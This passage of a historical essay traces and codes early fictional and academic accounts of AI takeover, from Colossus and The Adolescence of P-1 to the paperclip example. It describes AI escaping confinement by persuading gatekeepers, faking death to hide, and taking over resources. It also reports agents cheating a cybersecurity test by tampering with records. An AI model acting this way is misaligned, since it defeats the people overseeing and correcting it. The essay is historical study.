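I. J. Good wrote down his own arguments, so dating them mostly means choosing between a talk, a report and a printed volume. Some well-known remarks from the same decades survive only because someone else repeated them. By 2003 some of the most important texts were emails and web pages, which their owners could change or delete. The period's novels and other books are much easier to date.

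### Two books of 1966

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a supercomputer control of its nuclear missiles and discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two machines, Colossus and Guardian, demand to be connected, then pool their knowledge. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles to get it restored, and people's attempts to regain control come too late.

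The existing chronologies disagree about this plot. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, one of the two computers improves itself until it can take over the planet. In *Timeline of AI safety*, the two machines work together, which is closer to the book. The difference matters for comparing texts because, in the novel, rival states build the machines and humans lose control when the machines cooperate. The novel passes all four tests, and its stance is a warning. Dating it by the film version would place it four years too late.

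C. Maxwell Cade reached a similar conclusion in *Other Worlds Than Ours*, a non-fiction book of the same year. He expected building a superhumanly intelligent machine to take a national effort, so the nation that paid for it would want its help with major decisions. Withholding information from the machine would make those decisions worse, but withholding nothing would in effect hand over the government. Cade thought that a country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others. Every major power would then have to choose between "surrendering national control to mechanical ministers" and obeying a country that had already done so. He expected the process to end in a worldwide dictatorship.

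Cade overstates the dilemma about information, since a government could share nearly everything and still keep the final decision. His argument about competition still holds, because a government that saw the danger clearly might still give up its veto if a rival without one was making better decisions. This could happen without anyone giving a bad order or any machine rebelling. Cade's book passes all four tests and is also a warning.

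*Timeline of AI safety* calls the author "Cecil Maxwell", which leaves out his surname. Both chronologies give only the year for Jones's and Cade's books, so they don't show which came first.

### A program that plays dead

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that learns to break into computers and copy itself onto them. It later works out how to make itself more intelligent, and begins to protect itself and gather resources. It learns to fake its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people.

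*AI Risk & Opportunity* describes this with terms Bostrom introduced decades later, such as "treacherous turn". Skinner's advice to use words the author would have recognised is easy to follow here, because Ryan wrote about a program that plays dead. That deception is the novel's main addition. The same chronology credits John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) with the self-spreading program, but David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* had one, called VIRUS, in 1972. Ryan's novel passes the maker, autonomy and cause tests, but its scale is disputable because control of many computers is not yet harm to a society.

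By the 1980s some writers accepted the danger and wanted to go ahead anyway. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that we have very little choice about building them. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve or an asteroid will hit the Earth, and that a bigger and more competent culture is more likely to survive. This is a good reason to hurry only if the machines are less dangerous than the disasters they would prevent. Another of his examples, the expansion of the Sun, is too distant to justify hurrying.

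### Vinge's prisoner

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote "The Coming Technological Singularity" for a symposium held on 30–31 March 1993, and it appeared in the winter issue of *Whole Earth Review*. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after.

Some people hoped to keep such a machine locked up, with only a narrow channel to the outside world. Vinge asked readers to imagine being the prisoner, confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could offer the masters "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a reply that takes the masters ten seconds to type would take nearly four months of the prisoner's time.

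The analogy depends mainly on the prisoner's speed. Even a prisoner with four months to plan each sentence might fail to persuade a guard who had decided to ignore all advice. But people would have built the machine for its advice, so confinement has the same weakness as Good's off switch of 1970.

Yudkowsky tried out a version of the problem in two experiments in 2002. He played a confined AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper, and both times the gatekeeper released the AI. These results count against the objection that no sensible gatekeeper would ever give in, although two conversations between people can't show what a machine would do.

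### Remarks that somebody else wrote down

A reported remark needs two dates, one for when the speaker said it and one for the earliest record of it. The first is a range that ends with the earliest record or the speaker's death, whichever came first. Unless a recording or a note from the time survives, the exact wording should be attributed to the person who reported the remark.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. People often quote the passage as von Neumann's prediction of superhuman AI.

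Ulam gave no date for the conversation, which could have happened at any time in the roughly twenty years between the 1930s, when the two men met, and von Neumann's death in February 1957. Ulam was also paraphrasing, and it is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity". The sentence doesn't mention artificial agents, so it fails the maker and autonomy tests. Vinge quoted it in 1993 and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. A careful entry would read "by February 1957, printed May 1958, in Ulam's words".

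On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about an early mobile robot. It quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as warning that we might never get control back from computers and that, if we are lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. The best-known complaint is about another line, a forecast that machines would match average human intelligence within three to eight years, but it makes the line about pets less trustworthy too.

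The chronology can list the sentence under 1970 as Darrach's report, marked "attributed to Minsky". Anyone using it as evidence of what AI researchers feared at the time would need a tape, Darrach's notes or a similar statement that Minsky published himself. The sentence describes a machine takeover much as Butler's letter of 1863 does, but compares humans to pets rather than to horses and dogs.

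### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

Minsky is also credited with a much more influential example, in which a machine sets out to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To get enough computing power, the machine takes over the Earth's resources and leaves nothing for people. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that a mathematician proved the conjecture with AI in November 2026.

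The earliest record found so far is in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length web document that *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 15 June 2001. In this version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity in the process. In the glossary, Yudkowsky recalls first hearing the scenario from Minsky in slightly different words.

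If Yudkowsky remembered correctly, Minsky had told the story by June 2001, but nobody knows how much earlier. The scale of the disaster may have changed in the retelling, because in a later report, in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, the machine takes only the Earth's resources. Minsky's afterword to Vinge's story "True Names" is an obvious place to look for an earlier version. *AI Risk & Opportunity* dates the afterword to 1984 and lists it among texts about machines whose goals go wrong.

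Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen. The machine might have good goals but fail to foresee that its plan would kill people. He thought this unlikely, because a machine able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice, and researchers would see many smaller mistakes first. Alternatively, its designers might make the proof its highest goal. They would want the proof only so that someone could read it, but the machine's goal would not include readers, so it would lose nothing by killing them. He thought only extraordinary stupidity would lead anyone to build it that way. Both versions pass all four tests, and the second is a clear case of a wrongly specified goal.

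Later writers have credited the scenario differently. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* restates Yudkowsky's recollection as the claim that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions only Bostrom's use of the scenario in his 2014 book, so a reader who started there could date it at least thirteen years too late. Neither page is independent evidence of what Minsky said.

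### Who first wrote about paperclips?

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Bostrom (2003), uses the paperclip example twice. Bostrom first uses it to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the resulting superintelligence turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". This scenario passes all four tests, and Bostrom clearly meant it as a warning.

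For years most people credited him with the example. But Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips in passing on 11 March 2003 on the Extropians list, an email list for people with ambitious hopes for technology. He wrote of a hostile AI that had no human qualities except intelligence and was "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or present it as new.

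The evidence for the order is as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2002 | Yudkowsky runs the first of the confinement experiments that Bostrom's paper cites |
| 11 March 2003 | Yudkowsky mentions paperclips on the Extropians list |
| 28 July–2 August 2003 | The conference for Bostrom's paper takes place in Baden-Baden, Germany |
| 29 July–5 August 2003 | The paper appears on Bostrom's website, between two captures by the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages |
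| June 2004 | Earliest known discussion on SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 |
| February 2018 | Yudkowsky says on a podcast that, as far as he knows, the example is his |
| February 2023 | Yudkowsky offers $200 for an earlier message of his |

Yudkowsky comes first by date of publication. His message went out 139 days before the conference opened, and the public could read the list's archive. Only an earlier text by Bostrom would reverse this order.

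It is unclear which was written first. Bostrom's paper cites the confinement experiments, so he can't have finished it before March 2002, and he must have finished it by the end of July 2003. Authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so he may well have written the paperclip passages before 11 March 2003. His bibliography dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003 instead of 2001. He may have compiled the bibliography in 2003 and used the current year, but he could still have done that in January or February, before 11 March.

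Yudkowsky's later statements suggest what to look for, but they don't settle the matter, since he has an interest in the answer and was speaking 15 to 20 years afterwards. He remembers a message about losing control of an AI whose goals turn out to be most easily satisfied by making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The message of March 2003 is far less detailed, so he may be remembering a lost or overlooked one. Searches of the surviving Extropians and SL4 archives have found no earlier mention of paperclips. Those searches need to cover "paper clip" as well, because the spelling varies. *Instrumental convergence*, an old copy of a Wikipedia article, has both spellings within a few lines.

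Yudkowsky also says that people misunderstood the example. In his account, the designers give the machine some goal other than making paperclips, but its training or internal workings leave it pursuing something that looks random to us. In Bostrom's version, the programmers design the wrong goal themselves. The passing remark of March 2003 fits either reading, so Yudkowsky's explanation dates from 2018, when he gave it.

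*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Yudkowsky published in 2001 and Bostrom cited, made the general argument before the paperclip example appeared. It claims that a machine with almost any goal that more computing power would help it achieve has a reason to convert the whole solar system into computing hardware, even for a tiny gain, unless its goals include leaving people alone. The dispute over 2003 is therefore mainly about who chose paperclips as the example.

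### Reading a time stamp

The date on an email usually comes from the sender's computer, whose clock may be wrong. *Extropians*, an index to one folder of the list's archive, covers 1,633 messages, most of them apparently from August 2000. The first is dated July 1996 and the last February 2036. The archive software made the index in January 2003, so the last date is impossible. Replies are a better check on the date than the clock, because a message must have been sent before any reply that quotes it.

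Even when an email's timestamp is correct, its date can depend on the time zone. Max More (1996), the president of the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, answered a question about its archive at 18:03 Mountain Daylight Time on 3 August, when it was already 4 August in London. When messages are less than a day apart, a chronology should record the time zone or convert everything to universal time.

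A single email can also have more than one timestamp. Hibbard's (2006) message about two of Yudkowsky's draft papers has a sending time of 09:06 and a line that mail software added at 09:29. The sending time is the better estimate of when the author finished writing, and the later time can be used to check it. Hibbard sent the message to SL4 and three other lists, so if one archive disappears, another may still have a copy.

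### Pages that change

Edits to a web page can replace its earlier account of where an idea came from. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* page once credited Bostrom with first describing the idea. An editor changed this to conversations that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in about 2003, and a later edit credited Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list. LessWrong's old wiki still has the first version. Anyone citing such a page should give the date of the revision, because accurate quotations from different versions can disagree. They also should not count the latest wording as new evidence when it follows Yudkowsky's own claims.

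The rule for revised books also applies to web pages, with saved copies in place of editions. According to Bostrom's web page, its text is a "slightly revised" version of the printed paper. Compared with an older copy, the current page has updated links and "perseveres memory" corrected to "preserves memory", but both paperclip passages are the same. Captures from August 2003 to April 2004 are identical to one another. These copies are strong evidence for the web text of August 2003, but confirming the printed wording would still require the conference volume, where the paper is on pages 12–17.

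Catalogue pages can show dates other than a paper's publication date. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, has one listing for his paper that gives 2003, the year it came out, but uses the page numbers of a reprint. Another listing dates the reprint to 2009, on a page posted in December 2015.

### The lost years of the Extropians list

The Extropians list began in 1991, and *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Minsky among its prominent members. The list's first five years, which might have contained earlier versions of these examples, are missing. Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and quoted an explanation from Harvey Newstrom, a longtime member: only paying members could read the early list, they were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and nobody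 archived them.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* says the private period ended in 1998, but a commenter noted that the public archive includes messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser agreed that he had probably got the year wrong. In August 1996, More wrote that the archive had started a couple of weeks earlier, which puts the end of the private period in July 1996.

There may be a second gap, between the end of the original archive and the start of the successor list's archive. A commenter on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post about a searchable copy of some 130,000 messages, estimated this gap at about a year and a half. It comes after the message of 11 March 2003, which is in the original archive, so it can't contain an earlier message about paperclips.

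The email list's missing messages from 1991 to 1996 could include earlier descriptions. A member might have described a machine that turns the world into paperclips, or Minsky might have told the Riemann story there, and no search of the public archives would find it. Old members may still have copies on their own disks. In 1996 Max More suggested that they add their most significant messages to the archive, provided that anyone else they quoted agreed. For now, the claim that Yudkowsky was first to mention paperclips holds only for the messages found so far.

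## Comparing the descriptions feature by feature

In Butler's letter of 1863, machines keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. In "The Machine Stops", a Machine keeps people comfortable until it breaks down and they die. Both describe an AI-driven catastrophe, but they have little else in common. To compare them, a reader has to do what social scientists call coding, which means asking the same questions about every text and answering in a fixed set of words.

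### The coding sheet

| Feature | Question | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | What is it? | artificial creature, ordinary machinery, robots, one central machine, computer or program |
| Power | How does it gain power? | people improve it, people hand things over to it, people arm it, it reproduces, it designs better machines, it hides |
| Cause | Why does harm follow? | malice, revolt against servitude, competition, dependence, wrongly specified goal, misuse |
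| Speed | How fast does it happen? | sudden (weeks at most), years, gradual (a generation or more) |
| Outcome | What happens to people? | ruled, weakened, driven out, killed in part, extinct |
| Remedy | What might prevent or end it? | not building, destroying, switching off, setting better goals, leaving, none |

The cause needs the most careful definitions, because it is where readers are most likely to disagree:

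- Malice: the machine wants people to suffer or die.
- Revolt against servitude: the machine fights because people use it as a servant.
- Competition: machines take people's place, or the things people need, by being better at getting them. They needn't hate anyone.
- Dependence: people hand over so much that they weaken, or can't survive a breakdown.
- Wrongly specified goal: the harm comes from obedience. A score that the machine learns to maximise counts as an instruction.
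- Misuse: people turn the machine on other people, and the harm then goes beyond what they chose.

Each text gets one main cause and at most one secondary cause.

Butler's letter is a good text to practise on because two of its codes are debatable. He expects people to become the inferior race "in the course of ages", but he also says that machines are gaining on us day by day. The first phrase describes the outcome, so the code for speed is "gradual". The cause is harder to code. He predicts that machines will surpass us in power and self-control, which is competition. But he also says that more men become slaves to machines every day, and that machines without people would be at least as badly off as Britain would be without its animals or any foreign trade, so people and machines depend on each other. Competition is the main cause because the machines' superiority makes them our successors,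 and dependence is secondary.

### Sixteen texts and a warning from 2026

The years are of first publication, except that Good's is the year his report circulated and Christiano's is the year of his lecture. A dash marks a feature that still needs coding from the full text.

| Year | Text | Machine | Power | Cause | Speed | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1818 | Shelley, *Frankenstein* (one passage) | artificial creatures | they would reproduce | malice | gradual | human species in danger | not making the second creature |
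| 1863 | Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | ordinary machinery | people improve it | competition, dependence | gradual | ruled, but well kept | destroying every machine |
| 1879 | Eliot, "Shadows of the Coming Race" | unconscious machinery | it repairs and reproduces itself | competition, dependence | gradual | extinct | none |
| 1883 | De Chousy, *Ignis* | working machines | people improve them until they think | revolt | sudden | killed in part, one city besieged | switching off the electricity |
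| 1889 or 1890 | Grove, *The Wreck of a World* | locomotives and other engines | one engine makes the rest conscious | revolt, dependence | years | driven out of the continental US | leaving for Hawaii |
| 1909 | Forster, "The Machine Stops" | one central machine | people hand everything over to it | dependence | gradual, then sudden | everyone underground dies | living on the surface |
| 1920 | Čapek, *R.U.R.* | robots of living matter | people mass-produce and arm them | revolt, misuse | years | all but one killed | limiting production |
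| 1929 | Wright, "Automata" | machinery of all kinds | people prefer it, then it designs its successors | competition | gradual | extinct | a war that destroys machinery |
| 1935 | Campbell, "The Machine" | one central machine | it improves itself | dependence | gradual | weakened | the machine leaves |
| 1947 | Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | robots | they spread from planet to planet | wrongly specified goal | – | ruled, some by brain treatment | none |
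| 1953 | Dick, "Second Variety" | killer robots | they design new types and pass as people | misuse, wrongly specified goal | years | both armies hunted | – |
| 1959 | Good, IBM report | a machine that designs machines | it designs better machines | depends on its aims | sudden | Utopia or extermination | giving it the aim of serving people |
| 1960 | Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences" | learning machine | people let it act too fast to stop | wrongly specified goal | sudden | a country destroyed | making sure of the purpose first |
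| 1966 | Cade, *Other Worlds Than Ours* | computer | rival states hand decisions over to it | competition | gradual | ruled by a world dictatorship | none |
| 1977 | Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* | program | it copies itself and hides | competition | – | – | – |
| 2003 | Bostrom, paperclip example | computer | it becomes superintelligent | wrongly specified goal | – | Earth turned into factories | giving it friendly goals |
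| 2026 | Christiano, Hinton Lectures | very many AI agents | AI does the research that improves AI | wrongly specified goal | years, perhaps months | ruled, many perhaps killed | slowing down, shared safety standards |

The last row is for contrast. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the first of three lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces and transcribes the lectures. Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military.

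His explanation, as Wiblin summarizes it, begins with the claim that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes one of his examples, in which AI agents cheated on a cybersecurity test by tampering with records. Punishing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

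The code "wrongly specified goal" fits such a model only because a score counts as an instruction, since nobody tells the model to cheat. Wiener's war machine, which its makers scored on victories, had much the same fault. The Russian writer Anatoly Dneprov's story "Crabs on the Island" (1958) is an even closer match. Taylor and Dorin describe it in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of their 2020 book. An inventor releases self-replicating robots on a desert island to compete for metal, expecting the competition to produce better weapons. It does, and one of the robots kills him for the metal in his false teeth. He never told them to attack people, but he had set up a contest that rewarded finding metal. The story isn't in the table because only one man dies.

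Christiano's description also differs from the others in its evidence, because he could point to what AI systems had already done. He said his probabilities are still judgements. He put the chance of a takeover at about a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but hoped it would be much lower because they won't. Infobae adds that in September he had put catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These estimates are compatible because the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development.

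### Images and arguments

An author can present an image of a catastrophe without arguing that readers should expect one. An argument gives a reason that still applies outside the story. Grove's engines revolt because one locomotive has infected them with consciousness, which gave readers in 1890 an image of a revolt but no reason to expect one from real engines.

Butler argues in his letter that machinery is progressing so rapidly that its supremacy is "simply a question of time". One weakness is that he extends a trend without asking whether anything might stop it, but readers can examine each step and reject it. Eliot's narrator also gives an argument, while disowning its conclusion. Good, Wiener, Cade and Bostrom give arguments too, though most of their conclusions are conditional. Wiener, for example, says that a badly instructed war machine would be disastrous if nobody could interfere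 with it in time, but not that such a machine is likely.

Wright's story "Automata" contains a better argument than its plot suggests. In a passage that Glenn reprints, the narrator recalls that the horse died out when the steam-plough and the car arrived, and says that few men saw their own doom "logically foreshadowed" in this. Unlike horses, people own the machines and can try to keep a place for themselves, but ownership may not protect them. Wright argues that nobody decides for the whole species, because employers and households each replace people for reasons of their own. He adds that Londoners accepted a trial of one-way traffic although they had calculated beforehand that it would kill an extra hundred people, which suggests that people will trade lives for faster traffic.

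*R.U.R.* is a mixed case. The motives that keep shareholders and governments from limiting the number of robots also apply in the real world, but the revolt is an image because it depends on Dr. Gall secretly making some robots irritable. The other stories in the table are mainly images.

### Where each idea first appears

For each idea, the next table lists the earliest known image or argument separately from the earliest known argument. The last column gives the year under which Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists the idea.

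| Idea | First described | First argued for | Muehlhauser's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by evolving machines | Butler, 1863 | Butler, 1863 | 1863 |
| General revolt | De Chousy, 1883 | no text in the table | 1921 |
| Collapse through dependence | Forster, 1909 | no text in the table | not listed |
| Machines designing better machines | Wright, 1929 | Good, 1959 | 1948–1959 |
| Harmful obedience, on the scale of a society | Williamson, 1947 | Wiener, 1960 | 1947 |
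| Arms race | Čapek, 1920 | Cade, 1966 | 1966 |
| Concealment | Dick, 1953 (disguise) | no text in the table | 1977 |

Muehlhauser's rule covers new ideas as well as new arguments. If only arguments counted, his dates of 1959 and 1966 would stand. But he also lists four works of fiction, *R.U.R.*, "With Folded Hands", *Colossus* and *The Adolescence of P-1*, for the ideas in their plots. By that standard, earlier fiction with the same ideas belongs on the list too.

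The clearest correction is to the date for machines that design better machines. Wright described machines designing their own successors in 1929, and Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" was about machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves. Muehlhauser credits von Neumann with a precursor of the intelligence explosion in 1948–1949 and Good with the full idea in 1959. A reader commented that von Neumann may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines creating more intelligent machines. Muehlhauser knew of Campbell's story but cited it under Butler's 1863 entry rather than under the intelligence explosion.

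How much of the intelligence explosion these stories contain depends partly on whether the machines' evolution accelerates. It does in Campbell's story of the last humans, one of whom says that the machines' kind of evolution "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". That story has three of the idea's four parts and lacks only people's loss of control, since the machines stay on humanity's side. In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the makers set the machine to improve itself, which is close to what Good proposed 24 years later. The people in Wright's "Automata" certainly lose control. Taylor and Dorin write that Wright, Campbell and Dick all portray self-design as a way to speed up machine evolution. If that is right about "Automata", Wright had all four parts thirty years before Good. Good added the claim that, in the real world, a single capable enough machine would set off the process. Von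 Neumann's lectures of 1949 contain an earlier argument for part of this, but they weren't published until 1966. Another commenter found a hint of the explosion in something Good wrote in 1951, which is worth checking.

Muehlhauser's entry for 1921, "Robots as an existential risk", is right only in that *R.U.R.* is the first text in the table in which a revolt kills nearly everyone. A general revolt had already appeared in *Ignis*, and SF Encyclopedia calls Grove's novel an extremely early example of the type. Eliot had also described extinction, but without a revolt.

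No text in the table argues that real machines would revolt against servitude. A machine needs feelings to resent its work, so the author has to give it some. In Wilbur's translation of Ryner's 1896 story, the locomotive Jeanne tells her maker that by giving her all the functions of a living being, he also gave her his feelings. She complains that men pay locomotives too little to buy their own coal and melt them down when they are old. These are good reasons for her to revolt, but they don't show that an ordinary locomotive would.

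Muehlhauser could have cited *R.U.R.*, a play already on his list, for the arms race, because governments in it buy robots as soldiers. Dent's *Emperor of the If* (1926) makes the escalation more explicit, because each war leads people to depend on more machines until the machines start to revolt. The rivals' competition for greater intelligence was new in 1966. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano made a point similar to Cade's in his second lecture, when he spoke of the risks of not using AI systems while other companies and nations do.

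Muehlhauser's date for concealment needs only a partial correction. Dick's robots of 1953 already pass for human, but their disguise serves to get a weapon to its target. Muehlhauser's date still holds for machines that hide so that people stop looking for them, as Ryan's program of 1977 does by faking its own death.

Harmful obedience can stay dated to 1947 if the harm has to reach a whole society. Lucian's pestle had the same fault about 1,800 years earlier, but only in one house. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) comes close, since the machine ruins people by giving them all they need. But they decline because they stop making an effort, not because the machine takes an instruction too literally, so "dependence" is the better code.

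Muehlhauser's list doesn't include dependence on machines. Perhaps he left out "The Machine Stops" because Forster's Machine is hardly intelligent. Butler's *Erewhon* had argued in 1872 that reliance on machines would weaken people, but it didn't describe the machines breaking down.

### Other entries in Muehlhauser's list

Three more of his dates are too late.

The first feature is a world that machines run with nobody there to enjoy it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists this under 1970 and credits Good, but Eliot had described it in 1879 and Wright in 1929. Good added the comparison with the value of human societies.

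The entry for 1974 is about how little anyone can predict once a superintelligent machine exists. It quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to foresee the effects of an ultraintelligent device. Wright made nearly the same point 45 years earlier, in a passage of "Automata" that Taylor and Dorin quote. He wrote that people in the early twentieth century could no more have imagined what machines would lead to than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen a cathedral dome.

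Good opened his mid-1960s paper by claiming that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and the extract from Lukasiewicz also makes this claim before 1988. Muehlhauser dates the idea to 1988 and credits Moravec, who did add a list of the dangers that such machines, though dangerous themselves, could protect us from.

Two other entries hold up against earlier fiction. Muehlhauser credits Turing with describing, in 1951, a rapid passage from machine intelligence to machine takeover. In Williams's "The Mind Machine" (1919), an artificial mind seizes the world's machines almost at once, but its inventor had built it years before, so only the last step is fast. Good's 1970 argument that switching off the power might fail also still looks like the first. The computers in *Colossus* (1966) resist disconnection with missiles, whereas Good's machine would not need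 force because it would already have chosen the people who guard the switch.

In 1982, Good suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of ethics. No earlier text with this suggestion was found. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with his 1959 report, where he said that the important thing was to give the machines the right aim, because people would have to trust the machine's answers before they knew whether its aims were good.

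### Checking the codes with a second reader

One person's coding may reflect that person's habits, so the usual check is to have two people code the same texts separately, with the same sheet, and compare results only when both have finished. If possible, they should work from copies without names or dates, because a reader who knows that Good wrote a passage may be too quick to see an intelligence explosion in it.

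Counting how often they agree isn't enough, since two people who guessed would agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. In an invented case, two readers each decide whether competition is a cause of the harm in 20 texts:

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 9 | 2 |
| First reader: no | 2 | 7 |

They agree on 9 + 7 = 16 texts out of 20, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each reader said yes to 11 texts, or 55%, and no to 45%. If they had handed out those answers at random, both would have said yes with a probability of 0.55 × 0.55, and both no with a probability of 0.45 × 0.45. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the readers actually covered:

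kappa = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 20 texts, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.95.

Rare features are harder to code reliably than raw agreement suggests. Suppose the same readers look for concealment in 20 texts. They agree that it is present in 1 and absent in 17, and each reader finds it in one text where the other does not. They agree on 90% of the texts, but because each reader said no 90% of the time, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.44. Several ideas in the table of first appearances are similarly rare.

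The disagreements are the most useful result. For each one, the readers should check whether one of them missed a sentence or the definition was unclear. They would probably disagree about Butler's letter, where one might code "competition" as the main cause and the other "dependence". They may agree more on the old texts only because they have discussed them, so they need to test any rewritten definition on new ones.

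A high kappa doesn't prove that the codes are right, since both readers may tend to see later ideas in old texts. Kappa also measures agreement across the whole sheet, while a claim about a feature's first appearance depends on the code for a single text. Both readers should find self-designing machines in "Automata", and be able to point to the same sentence, before anyone claims that Wright described them in 1929.

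## Telling influence from independent invention

In 1929, S. Fowler Wright described machines that design their successors, thirty years before I. J. Good wrote his report for IBM. Good may have read Wright's "Automata", or a story that borrowed from it, or he may have worked out the idea himself. The dates show only that Wright did not take the idea from Good.

Two authors may also describe the same idea because they saw the same thing. In 1833 John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor, proposed machines that would make more of themselves, and assumed that their number would grow tenfold every year. According to Taylor, Etzler helped found a society in London in 1844 that attracted thousands of paying members and sent more than 200 of them to Venezuela. Disraeli published *Coningsby*, which contains the phrase "machines making machines", in the same year. He could easily have heard of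 Etzler, but he had visited Manchester the year before and could have got the phrase from a tour of its factories.

### Four grades of evidence

From strongest to weakest, the evidence for influence is:

1. Acknowledgement or citation: the later author names the earlier work.
2. Proof of access: a letter, a library record or a known conversation shows that the later author had met the earlier work or its ideas.
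3. Distinctive shared details: the two texts have something in common that few people would invent twice, such as the axe and the doubled servant in Lucian and Goethe.
4. Mere similarity: the two texts have a general idea in common.

The order isn't rigid. A shared mistake can prove copying without any record of access, and proof of access can be as good as an acknowledgement. Frigyes Karinthy, for example, translated *Gulliver's Travels* into Hungarian in 1914 and two years later published a novel continuing Gulliver's adventures, so we don't need a statement from him to know he had read Swift.

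Acquaintance needs more care as evidence of influence, because educated Victorians were nearly all connected. *Babbage Meets Darwin* mentions that Samuel Butler's grandfather was headmaster of Darwin's school. Butler was also distantly related by marriage to the theologian William Paley, who had imagined a self-reproducing watch in 1802, and Alfred Marshall married Paley's great-granddaughter. If such ties counted as proof of access, almost anyone in the period could have influenced anyone else. Acquaintance is useful evidence when the two people are known to have discussed the subject.

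The third and fourth grades differ in how often people would think of the detail unaided. In an invented example, 80% of authors who borrowed from *Erewhon* would show people growing weak, as would 50% of authors who wrote about machines without having read it. Finding this detail in a text then multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises a 50% chance to about 62%. A detail that 40% of borrowers would keep but only 2% of other authors would invent multiplies the odds by 20, which raises a 50% chance to about 95%.

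Each grade applies to a particular idea, since an author may take one idea from a book and find the rest elsewhere.

### What Butler's readers took from him

E. M. Forster's essay about Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, "A Book That Influenced Me", appeared in a collection in 1951, 42 years after "The Machine Stops". Forster called Butler "a master of the oblique" and admired his technique, which documents Butler's influence on his writing in general. H. G. Wells's influence on the story itself is documented, because Forster said in 1947 that he was reacting to one of Wells's early visions of a perfect future. Butler probably influenced the story too, since Forster could have borrowed from him while reacting to Wells, and the feeble bodies of the story's underground people match *Erewhon*.

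Alan Turing named *Erewhon* in his "Heretical Theory" talk when he said that machines would take control. He knew the book by October 1950, when he published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which cites the novel's three chapters on machines. (He dated the novel to 1865, seven years too early.) But a citation proves only that an author knew a text, and Turing's reasons for expecting a takeover differ from the mainly economic ones in *Erewhon*. He most likely used the novel as an illustration his audience would recognise.

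Norbert Wiener made more use of Butler. According to Freethink, he began his talk of late 1959 by saying that Butler's predictions had not come true, then argued that the situation had changed because machines had advanced so quickly. Monti quotes a later passage from the printed version, which says that better machines bring "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" nearer. The link to Butler is documented for the idea that machines might come to dominate people. The paper's more important argument, about the wrongly specified goal, had a different source, the story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener had been retelling since 1949.

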